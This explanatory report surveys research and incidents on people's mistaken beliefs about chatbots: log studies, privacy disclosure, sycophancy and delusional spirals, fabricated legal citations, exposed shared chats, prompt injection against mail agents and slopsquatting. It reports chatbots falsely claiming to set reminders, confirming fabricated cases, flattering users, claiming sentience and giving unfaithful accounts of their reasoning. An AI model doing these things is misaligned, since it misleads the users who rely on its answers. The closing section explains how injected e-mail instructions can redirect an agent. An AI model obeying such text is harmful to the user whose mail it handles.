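The table shows the four most common kinds of request. A refusal is a statement such as "I cannot" anywhere in the chatbot's replies. In the last column, each IP address counts as one user.

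| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Contained a refusal | Users who asked in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online material | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| Calculating an answer | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| Producing an image, plot, sound or video | 62 | 63% | 0% |

The other four kinds, such as expecting the chatbot to remember an earlier session, each appeared in five to eight conversations. It is debatable whether expecting a chatbot to do calculations is a misconception, because a language model can do a lot of arithmetic correctly without a calculator.

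Only 31% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal, and many of the other replies gave users no sign of the problem. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The chatbot wrote one with made-up column names. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to check that the data had loaded correctly, which pointed them away from the real cause. Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one. In another conversation, the refusal itself was misleading. The chatbot said it wouldn't collect data from a website because this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when in fact it couldn't because it had no web access.

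Users repeated requests to read web pages much more often than requests for pictures. Of the 144 users who expected the chatbot to read something online, 26 did so in more than one conversation, and those 26 account for nearly half of all such conversations. None of the 62 users who asked for an image or other non-text output was seen asking again. Users can easily tell when a picture is missing, but a summary of a page that the chatbot never opened looks like any other summary. One user who wanted a picture of a pendulum received several links that didn't display, then asked for a program to draw one instead.

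O'Brien and colleagues offer another explanation. People whose requests failed visibly may have stopped using the chatbot. The study's counting rules also made refusals look more common for everything in the table except web access. For example, the rules excluded users who asked for a plot and accepted a program that would draw it.

Many current chatbots can browse the web, run code and make images, so most of these requests would no longer be mistakes. The replies are more relevant today than the requests, because a chatbot that lacks a newer ability may also imitate it convincingly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products show outside the conversation which common features are missing, since a chatbot's own account of its abilities is unreliable.

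### Personal information in real chats

Surveys show that people who doubt that chatbots are private still use them for private matters. Chat logs show what users reveal, though estimates of how much they reveal depend on what researchers count.

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran an automatic detector on English conversations from WildChat and found personal details in over 70% of queries. This figure overstates self-disclosure, because the detector also counted names in stories and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. The detector also missed other sensitive information, such as a question about drug use that contained no names or numbers. The researchers then used GPT-4 to label 5,000 conversations by topic and found that almost 15% touched on sensitive matters of this sort.

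WildChat users had agreed to share their chats, which may have made some of them more careful. Others may have chosen the service to keep erotic or forbidden requests away from their own OpenAI accounts. Two later studies avoided these problems by asking people to donate their existing ChatGPT histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected histories from 300 regular users in the United States and four European countries. It used GPT-4o to detect personal data, which appeared in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to detect personal information in 1.24 million messages from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found it in 34.5% of the messages. The two studies used different definitions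 and different models, so their results don't show whether people in one group of countries reveal more than people in the other.

People often reveal personal details because the task requires it. In WildChat, the detector found such details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. In the donated histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, personal details appeared in more than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails, about as often as in conversations about health. Someone who wants a cover letter has to describe their work, whether or not they trust the chatbot. The details may also be about someone else, as in one WildChat request for help with a recommendation letter, which included the student's marks.

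Work and education made up a quarter of the personal messages that Zaman and Garimella identified, followed by lifestyle and habits (19%) and mood or personality (12%). Physical health made up 4% and account credentials only 2%, but that 2% is about 8,000 messages, and a leaked password can do more immediate damage than leaked details about a hobby. Users' openness changed little over time. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52% of their personal messages.

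People may reveal more to a chatbot that sounds human. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 26% of turns when ChatGPT used human-like language, such as expressions of sympathy, and in 20% when it didn't. But a user who mentions an illness is more likely to get a sympathetic reply, so the disclosure may have caused the human-like language.

Leaving out their names protects users less than they might expect. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people directly stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then used Llama 3.3 to infer the writers' traits from the rest. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indian users and 53% of the Pakistani users. Clues such as language made this easier, but the model also relied on stereotypes that often led to wrong answers. It classified only half of the women as women, partly because it treated technical questions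 as a sign that the writer was a man. Users who leave out their names may therefore still reveal where they live, or a company may draw false conclusions about them.

Mireshghallah and colleagues found a real passport number in the published WildChat data. The person who typed it may have misunderstood the sharing agreement, forgotten it or decided that the help was worth the risk, so disclosures like this one don't show that users misunderstood who could read their chats.

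### Judgement, attachment and delusions

AI companies can search far more conversations than outside researchers can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

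When users developed distorted views of reality, it was usually because Claude agreed with what they already suspected, rather than because it made something up. A user might suspect that someone was watching them, Claude would emphatically confirm it, and the user would build on that answer. Users who let Claude judge for them asked it who was right in a quarrel, or had it write messages to partners and relatives, which they sent unchanged. Some later told Claude they regretted sending them.

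Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases alone made up under 0.1% of all conversations for each of the three problems. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This supports the general pattern more than the severe rates, which would change a lot if the model mistook even a few moderate cases for severe ones.

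Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority or was strongly attached to it. This fits the idea that seeing a chatbot as an authority leads people to follow it uncritically. But the same model rated both the belief and the outcome from the same conversation, and people in a crisis may be more likely to defer to anyone. Some users who called Claude "Master" were playing a role, so the word is weak evidence of what they believed.

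Karnam and colleagues found a similar problem with signs of anthropomorphism. GPT-4o flagged 22.5% of participants' messages as possibly treating ChatGPT like a person, mostly because the messages addressed it as "you". The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, but companionship made up only about 9% of the average participant's turns, and much of it was role-play.

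The share of conversations in which participants followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions also rose, from about 11% before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost half afterwards. But ChatGPT had started making more suggestions, and following one could mean just answering a question or accepting an offer to continue. The increase is therefore weak evidence that people had become more willing to let a chatbot decide for them.

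Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations. A classifier measured sycophancy in these conversations by checking whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, with higher rates in those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Sycophantic guidance conversations therefore made up about 0.5% of all conversations.

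OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. The table compares these rates with those from Claude.ai, which are measured per conversation rather than per user.

| Study | What the classifier looked for | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
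| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe risk of a distorted view of reality | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048% | Conversations |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted OpenAI's rates into people, using the 800 million who were then using ChatGPT each week:

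0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people

That is how many people show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people with heightened attachment.

False alarms could account for much of the 560,000. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 users who had no such signs, it would produce about 240,000 false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The total also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, and whose illness may be unrelated to their beliefs about it.

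Rates per conversation are harder to convert into numbers of people affected. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would pose a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The 300 people in Karnam and colleagues' study had about 460 conversations each. If severe-risk conversations were spread evenly, about 30% of people with that many conversations would have had at least one. If they were concentrated among a few vulnerable users, the share would be far smaller, but those users would have them repeatedly. Emotional use seems to be concentrated. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that most users sampled had fairly neutral or task-oriented conversations, while some of the heaviest users often had emotional ones.

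In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They defined 28 kinds of message and used a Gemini model to label the messages. The model's agreement with human labels was 0.57, compared with 0.61 among humans. It labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as showing signs of sycophancy. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

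These percentages don't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users, because the researchers chose people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the 80% figure doesn't show that these chatbots flattered people more than usual. In these logs, chatbots often supplied or reinforced the belief that they had minds. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, or that long conversations may weaken the chatbots' safeguards.

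### What the logs leave out

The chatbot that promised a reminder had no way to send one, but we can't tell from the log whether the user missed the call. Sharma and colleagues could identify a regretted decision only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they regard their rates of actual distortion as lower limits. Most users who had adopted a distorted view of reality expressed no regret. User ratings would not have revealed the problem either, because interactions with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

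A mistaken belief that causes no trouble is even harder to see in a log. A chatbot that can't run code may still predict the output of a few simple lines correctly, so a user who thinks it ran them has no reason to complain. People with accurate beliefs are also hard to identify. Someone who knows that a chatbot can't open links may paste in the text of the page, which looks like any other request. Without these people to compare against, researchers can count the mistakes in a log but can't tell how many a better understanding would have prevented.

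People who avoid chatbots don't appear in the logs. A company that studied only its own logs would find many users who expect too much of its chatbot but miss everyone who expects so little that they never try it.

Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI released its rates in an announcement that unwanted replies, by its own definitions, had fallen by 65% to 80%. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so others can at least apply them to different chats. Outside researchers can also collect donated chat histories, but only from people willing to share them. Karnam and colleagues paid participants five dollars for their histories, and people with the most private ones were probably the least likely to accept.

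## Incidents in which professionals did not check a model's work

A chat log usually ends before the user acts on an answer. Court records sometimes show what happened next, because a judge who finds invented cases in a brief can question the lawyers under oath about what they believed and did.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and he needed earlier court decisions that supported this.

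Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT but had heard of it from the press and his family. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), he testified that he assumed it was "like a super search engine". This version of the common belief that chatbots look up their answers led him to use ChatGPT for a task it was unfit for.

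He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy extends the time limit, and it produced a general argument with no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. ChatGPT made cases up, where a search engine might have found nothing.

Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. LoDuca's mistaken belief was about Schwartz's research, so learning about language models might not have corrected it.

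Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the cases. In April the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. By then Schwartz had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and hadn't found it. He testified that he had thought ChatGPT must have found the cases somewhere and that they might be unpublished. On 25 April the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The *Varghese* excerpt began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

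Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine can explain the brief of 1 March, but it explains the April filing much less well. By then the other side, the court and Schwartz himself had all failed to find *Varghese*. Judge Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. Because the court had raised the matter on its own initiative, it could penalise the lawyers only for bad faith, which gave Schwartz a strong reason to claim ignorance.

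Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, and to send letters to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April. By then, Avianca's lawyers had already spent time searching for cases that didn't exist, and the later filings took up more of the court's and the airline's time. In August 2026, another federal judge declined to penalise a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, and contrasted him with the lawyer in *Mata* who had kept silent (Choe-Groves, 2026).

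### Asking a model to vouch for itself

At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases it had given him were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases.

He gave two accounts of this exchange. In May he said that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he asked before filing and believed the answer. In June he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions on 4 May, when he already suspected that the opinions were invented, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. If the second account is true, ChatGPT's assurance did no harm, because the court already had all the invented opinions.

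A Texas case the same month links this belief more directly to harm. Rolling Stone reported that an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce had pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He told the students that they would get a zero for any work ChatGPT twice labelled as its own. ChatGPT had no access to other people's conversations and no reliable way to recognise its own prose. Someone then gave it a passage from the instructor's doctoral thesis, and its response was that a program like ChatGPT could have written that too.

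The university said that no student had failed the course or missed graduation because of this, though some received a temporary "incomplete" grade. It cleared several students, and one admitted to using ChatGPT in the course. The instructor probably ran this test because he believed that ChatGPT could recognise its own work. He may already have suspected the students, but this belief made ChatGPT's answers look like proof.

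When a chatbot confirms that a citation is real, the value of that answer depends on how often it also confirms invented ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 citations are invented, and that a chatbot confirms all 80 real ones and 15 of the invented ones. Of the 95 it confirms, 15 (16%) are invented, down from 20% of the original 100. The user has caught five invented citations by asking, but a user who then trusts the other 95 may be worse off than one who kept doubting all 100.

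Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that models have some information about their own mistakes, but a model's written account of itself may not reflect what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the addition, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in schools.

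A model's account of its reasoning can also leave out what decided its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models have a limited ability to detect their own internal states. Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

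These models are no longer current, and newer ones may describe themselves more accurately. Asking whether a case is real is a much better check when the product can search the web, though the user still has to open the link.

### The count in late 2026

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions on AI-fabricated material called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally lists a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, though he includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The table combines the database's figure for May 2026 with figures from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the legal data company Vaquill, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

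| Date | Decisions listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The total keeps growing, but new cases seem to be appearing more slowly. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely attributes the slowdown to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

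Part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding decisions. The list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 counted so far for the whole quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were probably older decisions. Later additions will raise the recent figures too, though it would take many of them to erase the decline.

Most of the people in these cases are not lawyers. As of 12 October, Vaquill had counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee classifies 64% of his 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His list includes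 suspected and disputed cases.

### Whether ignorance still explains it

When *Mata* became news, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that assumption naive.

Far more lawyers now use AI, so the rising number of cases doesn't by itself show that the publicity failed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Individual users may have become more careful even as the number of cases grew.

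Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which ignorance is a poor explanation for a lawyer's failure to check his brief. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer who signed it chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking it himself. More than 200 of the firm's employees had completed training in AI ethics. The judge fined him $2,500 but ordered no more training, because he had already taken several courses and was helping to run the firm's own.

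This lawyer must have known that AI tools make things up. If he held a mistaken belief, it was probably that his colleagues had caught any errors. LoDuca had made a similar assumption about Schwartz. Someone can understand language models in general and still not know whether a colleague has opened a particular case. Even after the defendants complained, the first correction in *Leiske* only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

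Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised in April 2026 for fabricated and misquoted authorities in an emergency motion, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm had policies and training on AI, and that the opposing lawyers found the errors. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review had missed them.

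Time pressure may have contributed to some of these errors, but deadlines are common in litigation and these reports don't compare rushed filings with unhurried ones. One filing was an emergency motion. In another Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, and the judge fined the two other lawyers but not him (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Time pressure is a weak explanation for *Mata*, because the court had given the lawyers an extra month to reply to Avianca and Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a citation.

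Unclear responsibility is a better-supported explanation, because the person who signed the brief had relied on someone else's work in *Mata*, *Leiske* and, it seems, the local lawyer's case. These are still only a few cases, and the press pays more attention to prominent firms, whereas at a small firm the same lawyer may do the research, write the brief and sign it.

Some lawyers may also hold newer versions of Schwartz's belief. One is that a research product sold to lawyers can't invent anything because it searches real decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such products, though the products may have improved since. Another is that whatever appears on a search page comes from a website. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) reports that a British prosecutor cited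 an imaginary case in 2026, which the Guardian understood had come from an AI response generated during an internet search. Schwartz's mistake of taking a chatbot for a search engine has become easier to make now that search engines include chatbots.

Checking also takes more work when the errors are subtle. A quick search can show that a case doesn't exist, but the cases in *Leiske* were real, and someone had to read them to see that the brief misdescribed them. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academics using chatbots for their own research. Checking was harder when answers didn't show their sources or didn't match them, even for people whose work depends on checking. None of those who used Gemini tried its double-check feature. When checking takes this much effort, a professional who knows that models fabricate may still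 skip it.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

Incident reports can show that a belief can lead to harm, and at what point someone could have prevented it. In *Mata*, looking up one citation before 1 March would have been enough to show that something was wrong. A single case can also disprove a general claim, such as that lawyers with AI training don't file fabricated quotations.

They can't show how often people take that path. The number of cases on a list is roughly

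*F* · *e* · *d*

where *F* is the number of filings written with AI, *e* is the share of them that contain fabricated material, and *d* is the chance that someone notices, a court writes about it and the list's keeper finds the decision. Suppose a list gains 400 cases. That could mean 100,000 filings, of which 2% contain fabrications and a fifth of those come to light. It could also mean a million filings, of which 0.05% contain fabrications and four fifths come to light. The error rate is 40 times higher in the first case.

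Nobody knows the value of *F*. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. It also reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Even a reliable figure for one county would be weak evidence about other courts or other kinds of filing.

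Mistakes are also more likely to be detected in some professions than in others. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case in a brief, and judges publish what they find. No opponent checks a consultant's report or a teacher's lesson plan in this way. The large number of legal incidents therefore doesn't show that lawyers check a model's work less than other professionals do.

Reports can be wrong about whether AI was involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a tracker of AI failures that listed a Nebraska case with two fictitious citations. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write the passage, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. Her denial doesn't settle the matter, because lawyers sometimes hide their use of AI. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and didn't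 disclose that an AI tool had produced them.

Researchers could estimate how often professionals fail to check a model's work by drawing filings at random, including unchallenged ones, and checking every citation. To learn how much of this comes from mistaken beliefs, they would also have to ask the people who wrote the filings, without any penalty for honest answers.

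## Incidents of exposed conversations and over-trusted agents

The lawyers in *Mata* and *Leiske* trusted text that a model had written. People also make serious mistakes about the product around the model, such as misjudging who can read a conversation or what will stop an agent from deleting their mail.

### Shared chats in search results

ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link. For a short time in 2025, users who created one also saw a checkbox for making the chat "discoverable", with a caveat in smaller text that it could then appear in search results. On 30 July, Fast Company reported that thousands of these conversations were appearing in Google search results. The results didn't identify the users, according to an Ars Technica article copied in Holburn's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025), but some people had included personal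 details in their chats.

The checkbox's label was easy to misread. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT removes the ability for conversations to be displayed by search engines* suggests that users might have mistaken the checkbox for a terms-of-service prompt, or thought that a friend couldn't open the link unless they ticked it. Someone with the second belief would tick the box to share the chat with one person.

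OpenAI at first defended the label as clear enough, then removed the option on 31 July. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) reports that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called the option a "short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations". Stuckey said it had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

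Early reports put the number of indexed chats at about 4,500. A researcher later collected nearly 100,000, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Neither figure measures how many people misunderstood the checkbox, because both include harmless chats that their owners may have wanted to publish. Removing the option didn't delete copies others had already made. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes another collection of shared chats on the Internet Archive.

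Meta's AI app, released in April 2025, had a "Discover" feed that showed users' conversations to everyone. By June, people had posted home addresses and information about court cases to the feed, apparently without meaning to (SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025)). Although posting took two steps and the app showed a small disclaimer, Android Authority reports that many users seemed to think the Share button saved the conversation privately.

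The security expert Rachel Tobac, quoted in *Meta AI makes search history public, raising privacy concerns*, blamed expectations people had formed with other chatbots, which don't publish prompts in a social media feed. Meta said users knew they were sharing publicly. The Mozilla Foundation disagreed in its petition *Meta* (2025) and asked the company to use the phone's standard sharing menu and to notify people who had already posted. The foundation says more than 10,000 people signed the petition.

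Similar exposures followed with other chatbots. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) found transcripts from xAI's chatbot Grok on Google. In July 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that shared Claude chats had also appeared on Google, some with names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Claude's users had only pressed "share" to create a link, usually to send to one person or a small group.

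Anthropic told Nolan that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats, that nobody can guess the links, and that people who share a conversation are making it public. The chats soon stopped appearing in the Google search that had revealed them, but many links still worked for anyone who had them.

Anthropic's reply is fair to users who post a link on a public website, where a search engine can find it. It is less fair to someone who sends a link to a colleague, who may then post it. A company can tell search engines not to list shared chats, or require recipients to sign in. Some users were careless, but people made much the same mistake with four companies' products, so the design is probably at fault too. These users needed to know what the share button did, which they would not have learned by studying how a language model works.

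### Whether chats are confidential in court

A lawsuit can make a chat public even if nobody has shared it. According to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), the Washington Post reported in August 2026 that a growing number of Americans had had their private conversations with chatbots revealed in court.

One of the first rulings on the subject concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive whom US prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after learning that he was under investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searched his home that November and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued on two grounds that the government had no right to read them, and Rakoff (2026) rejected both in *United States v. Heppner*.

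One was attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Rakoff pointed out that Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy said the company collected users' conversations, used them to train Claude and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers, and any privileged information he had typed into Claude had lost its protection.

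Rakoff found it a "closer call" whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it, so the ruling doesn't settle that situation.

The other ground was the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it didn't apply, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

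Rakoff decided what Heppner could reasonably have expected, but made no finding about what Heppner believed. The agents found the documents at Heppner's home, and could have done so even if Anthropic had kept no logs. A mistaken belief about the company's records would therefore also do little to explain how the government got the documents.

Other courts have been more protective. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) and Fischer's (2026) ruling in *Assini v Hayward*.

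| Case and court | Date in 2026 | Who used the chatbot | Ruling on work product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan | 10 February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, because ChatGPT is a tool and not a person |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado | 30 March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Can be protected, but the plaintiff must name the tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court | 3 June | Non-lawyer on the plaintiff's side | Can be protected, but the plaintiff must hand over case materials it gave to ChatGPT |
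| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court | 4 June | Defendant without a lawyer | OpenAI need not produce the chats |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, federal court in Florida | 21 October | Defendant | No automatic protection, but the defendant can claim it document by document |

The law firm Foley & Lardner says courts are split over whether giving information to a chatbot waives work-product protection. But Judge Rakoff treated disclosure to the chatbot as a reason to deny only attorney-client privilege. He denied work-product protection because the lawyers had no part in preparing the documents, so the courts mainly disagree about who can create protected material.

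In *AI Discovery After Heppner*, Gregg and Clinton (2026) suggest that people without lawyers receive more protection because they act as their own advocates. This explanation fits three of the cases. But the plaintiff in *Tate Group* was a company, and the Florida court said that protection can cover material prepared without a lawyer's direction.

It is therefore hard to say whether a user who expects confidentiality is making a mistake. The judge in *Morgan* thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from a chatbot, even for people who know a company stores their data, while Rakoff thought Heppner could not reasonably have expected any. The more protective rulings also cover only material prepared for litigation, so they would not protect someone who tells a chatbot about an affair a year before the divorce.

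Chats can also become evidence in other people's lawsuits. On 5 January 2026, a federal court upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT logs for news organisations and others suing it over copyright, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The logs are de-identified, but Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that this may not hide everything about the writers.

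### Why an agent may obey a stranger

When an agent reads a user's mail, a stranger might send an e-mail instructing the agent to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

It can work because the user's request, the company's standing instructions and the e-mail all reach the model as tokens in the same context window. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from, and developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over those in a document. This training makes the model less likely to follow the e-mail's instructions, but can't guarantee that it won't, because commands don't reach the model through a separate channel that strangers can't write to.

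A model can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. Someone who asks an agent to submit an expense claim expects it to follow the directions on the form. The agent has to work out which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write instructions that falsely appear to do so.

Users who think of the agent as a human assistant may assume that it will notice when a supplier's e-mail makes a strange request. They may then give it access to their mail, files and bank account all at once. A few successful tests can strengthen that belief without giving much evidence for it. Suppose that a model resists 99% of injected instructions. It would probably pass ten tests in a row, but if an attacker sends 200 messages and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is

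1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The damage from an injected instruction depends on what the agent can do. An instruction that may only produce a misleading summary when the agent can just read mail may leak the contents of the inbox when it can also send mail. A user can therefore reduce the risk by withholding permission to send, or by giving the agent a separate account with little in it, without judging how well the model resists such instructions.

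Software can also show the user each outgoing message and wait for approval before sending it. This leaves the decision to the user instead of the model, but it works only if the user reads what they approve. Like operators who hear too many false alarms, someone who approves fifty harmless messages a day may stop paying attention.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build on ready-made code, called packages, which they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. This is usually harmless, because the installation fails and the programmer sees an error. But almost anyone can register a new package. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker finds a name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under it. The installation then succeeds, and the programmer may take this as proof that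 the model was right when they have actually run the attacker's code.

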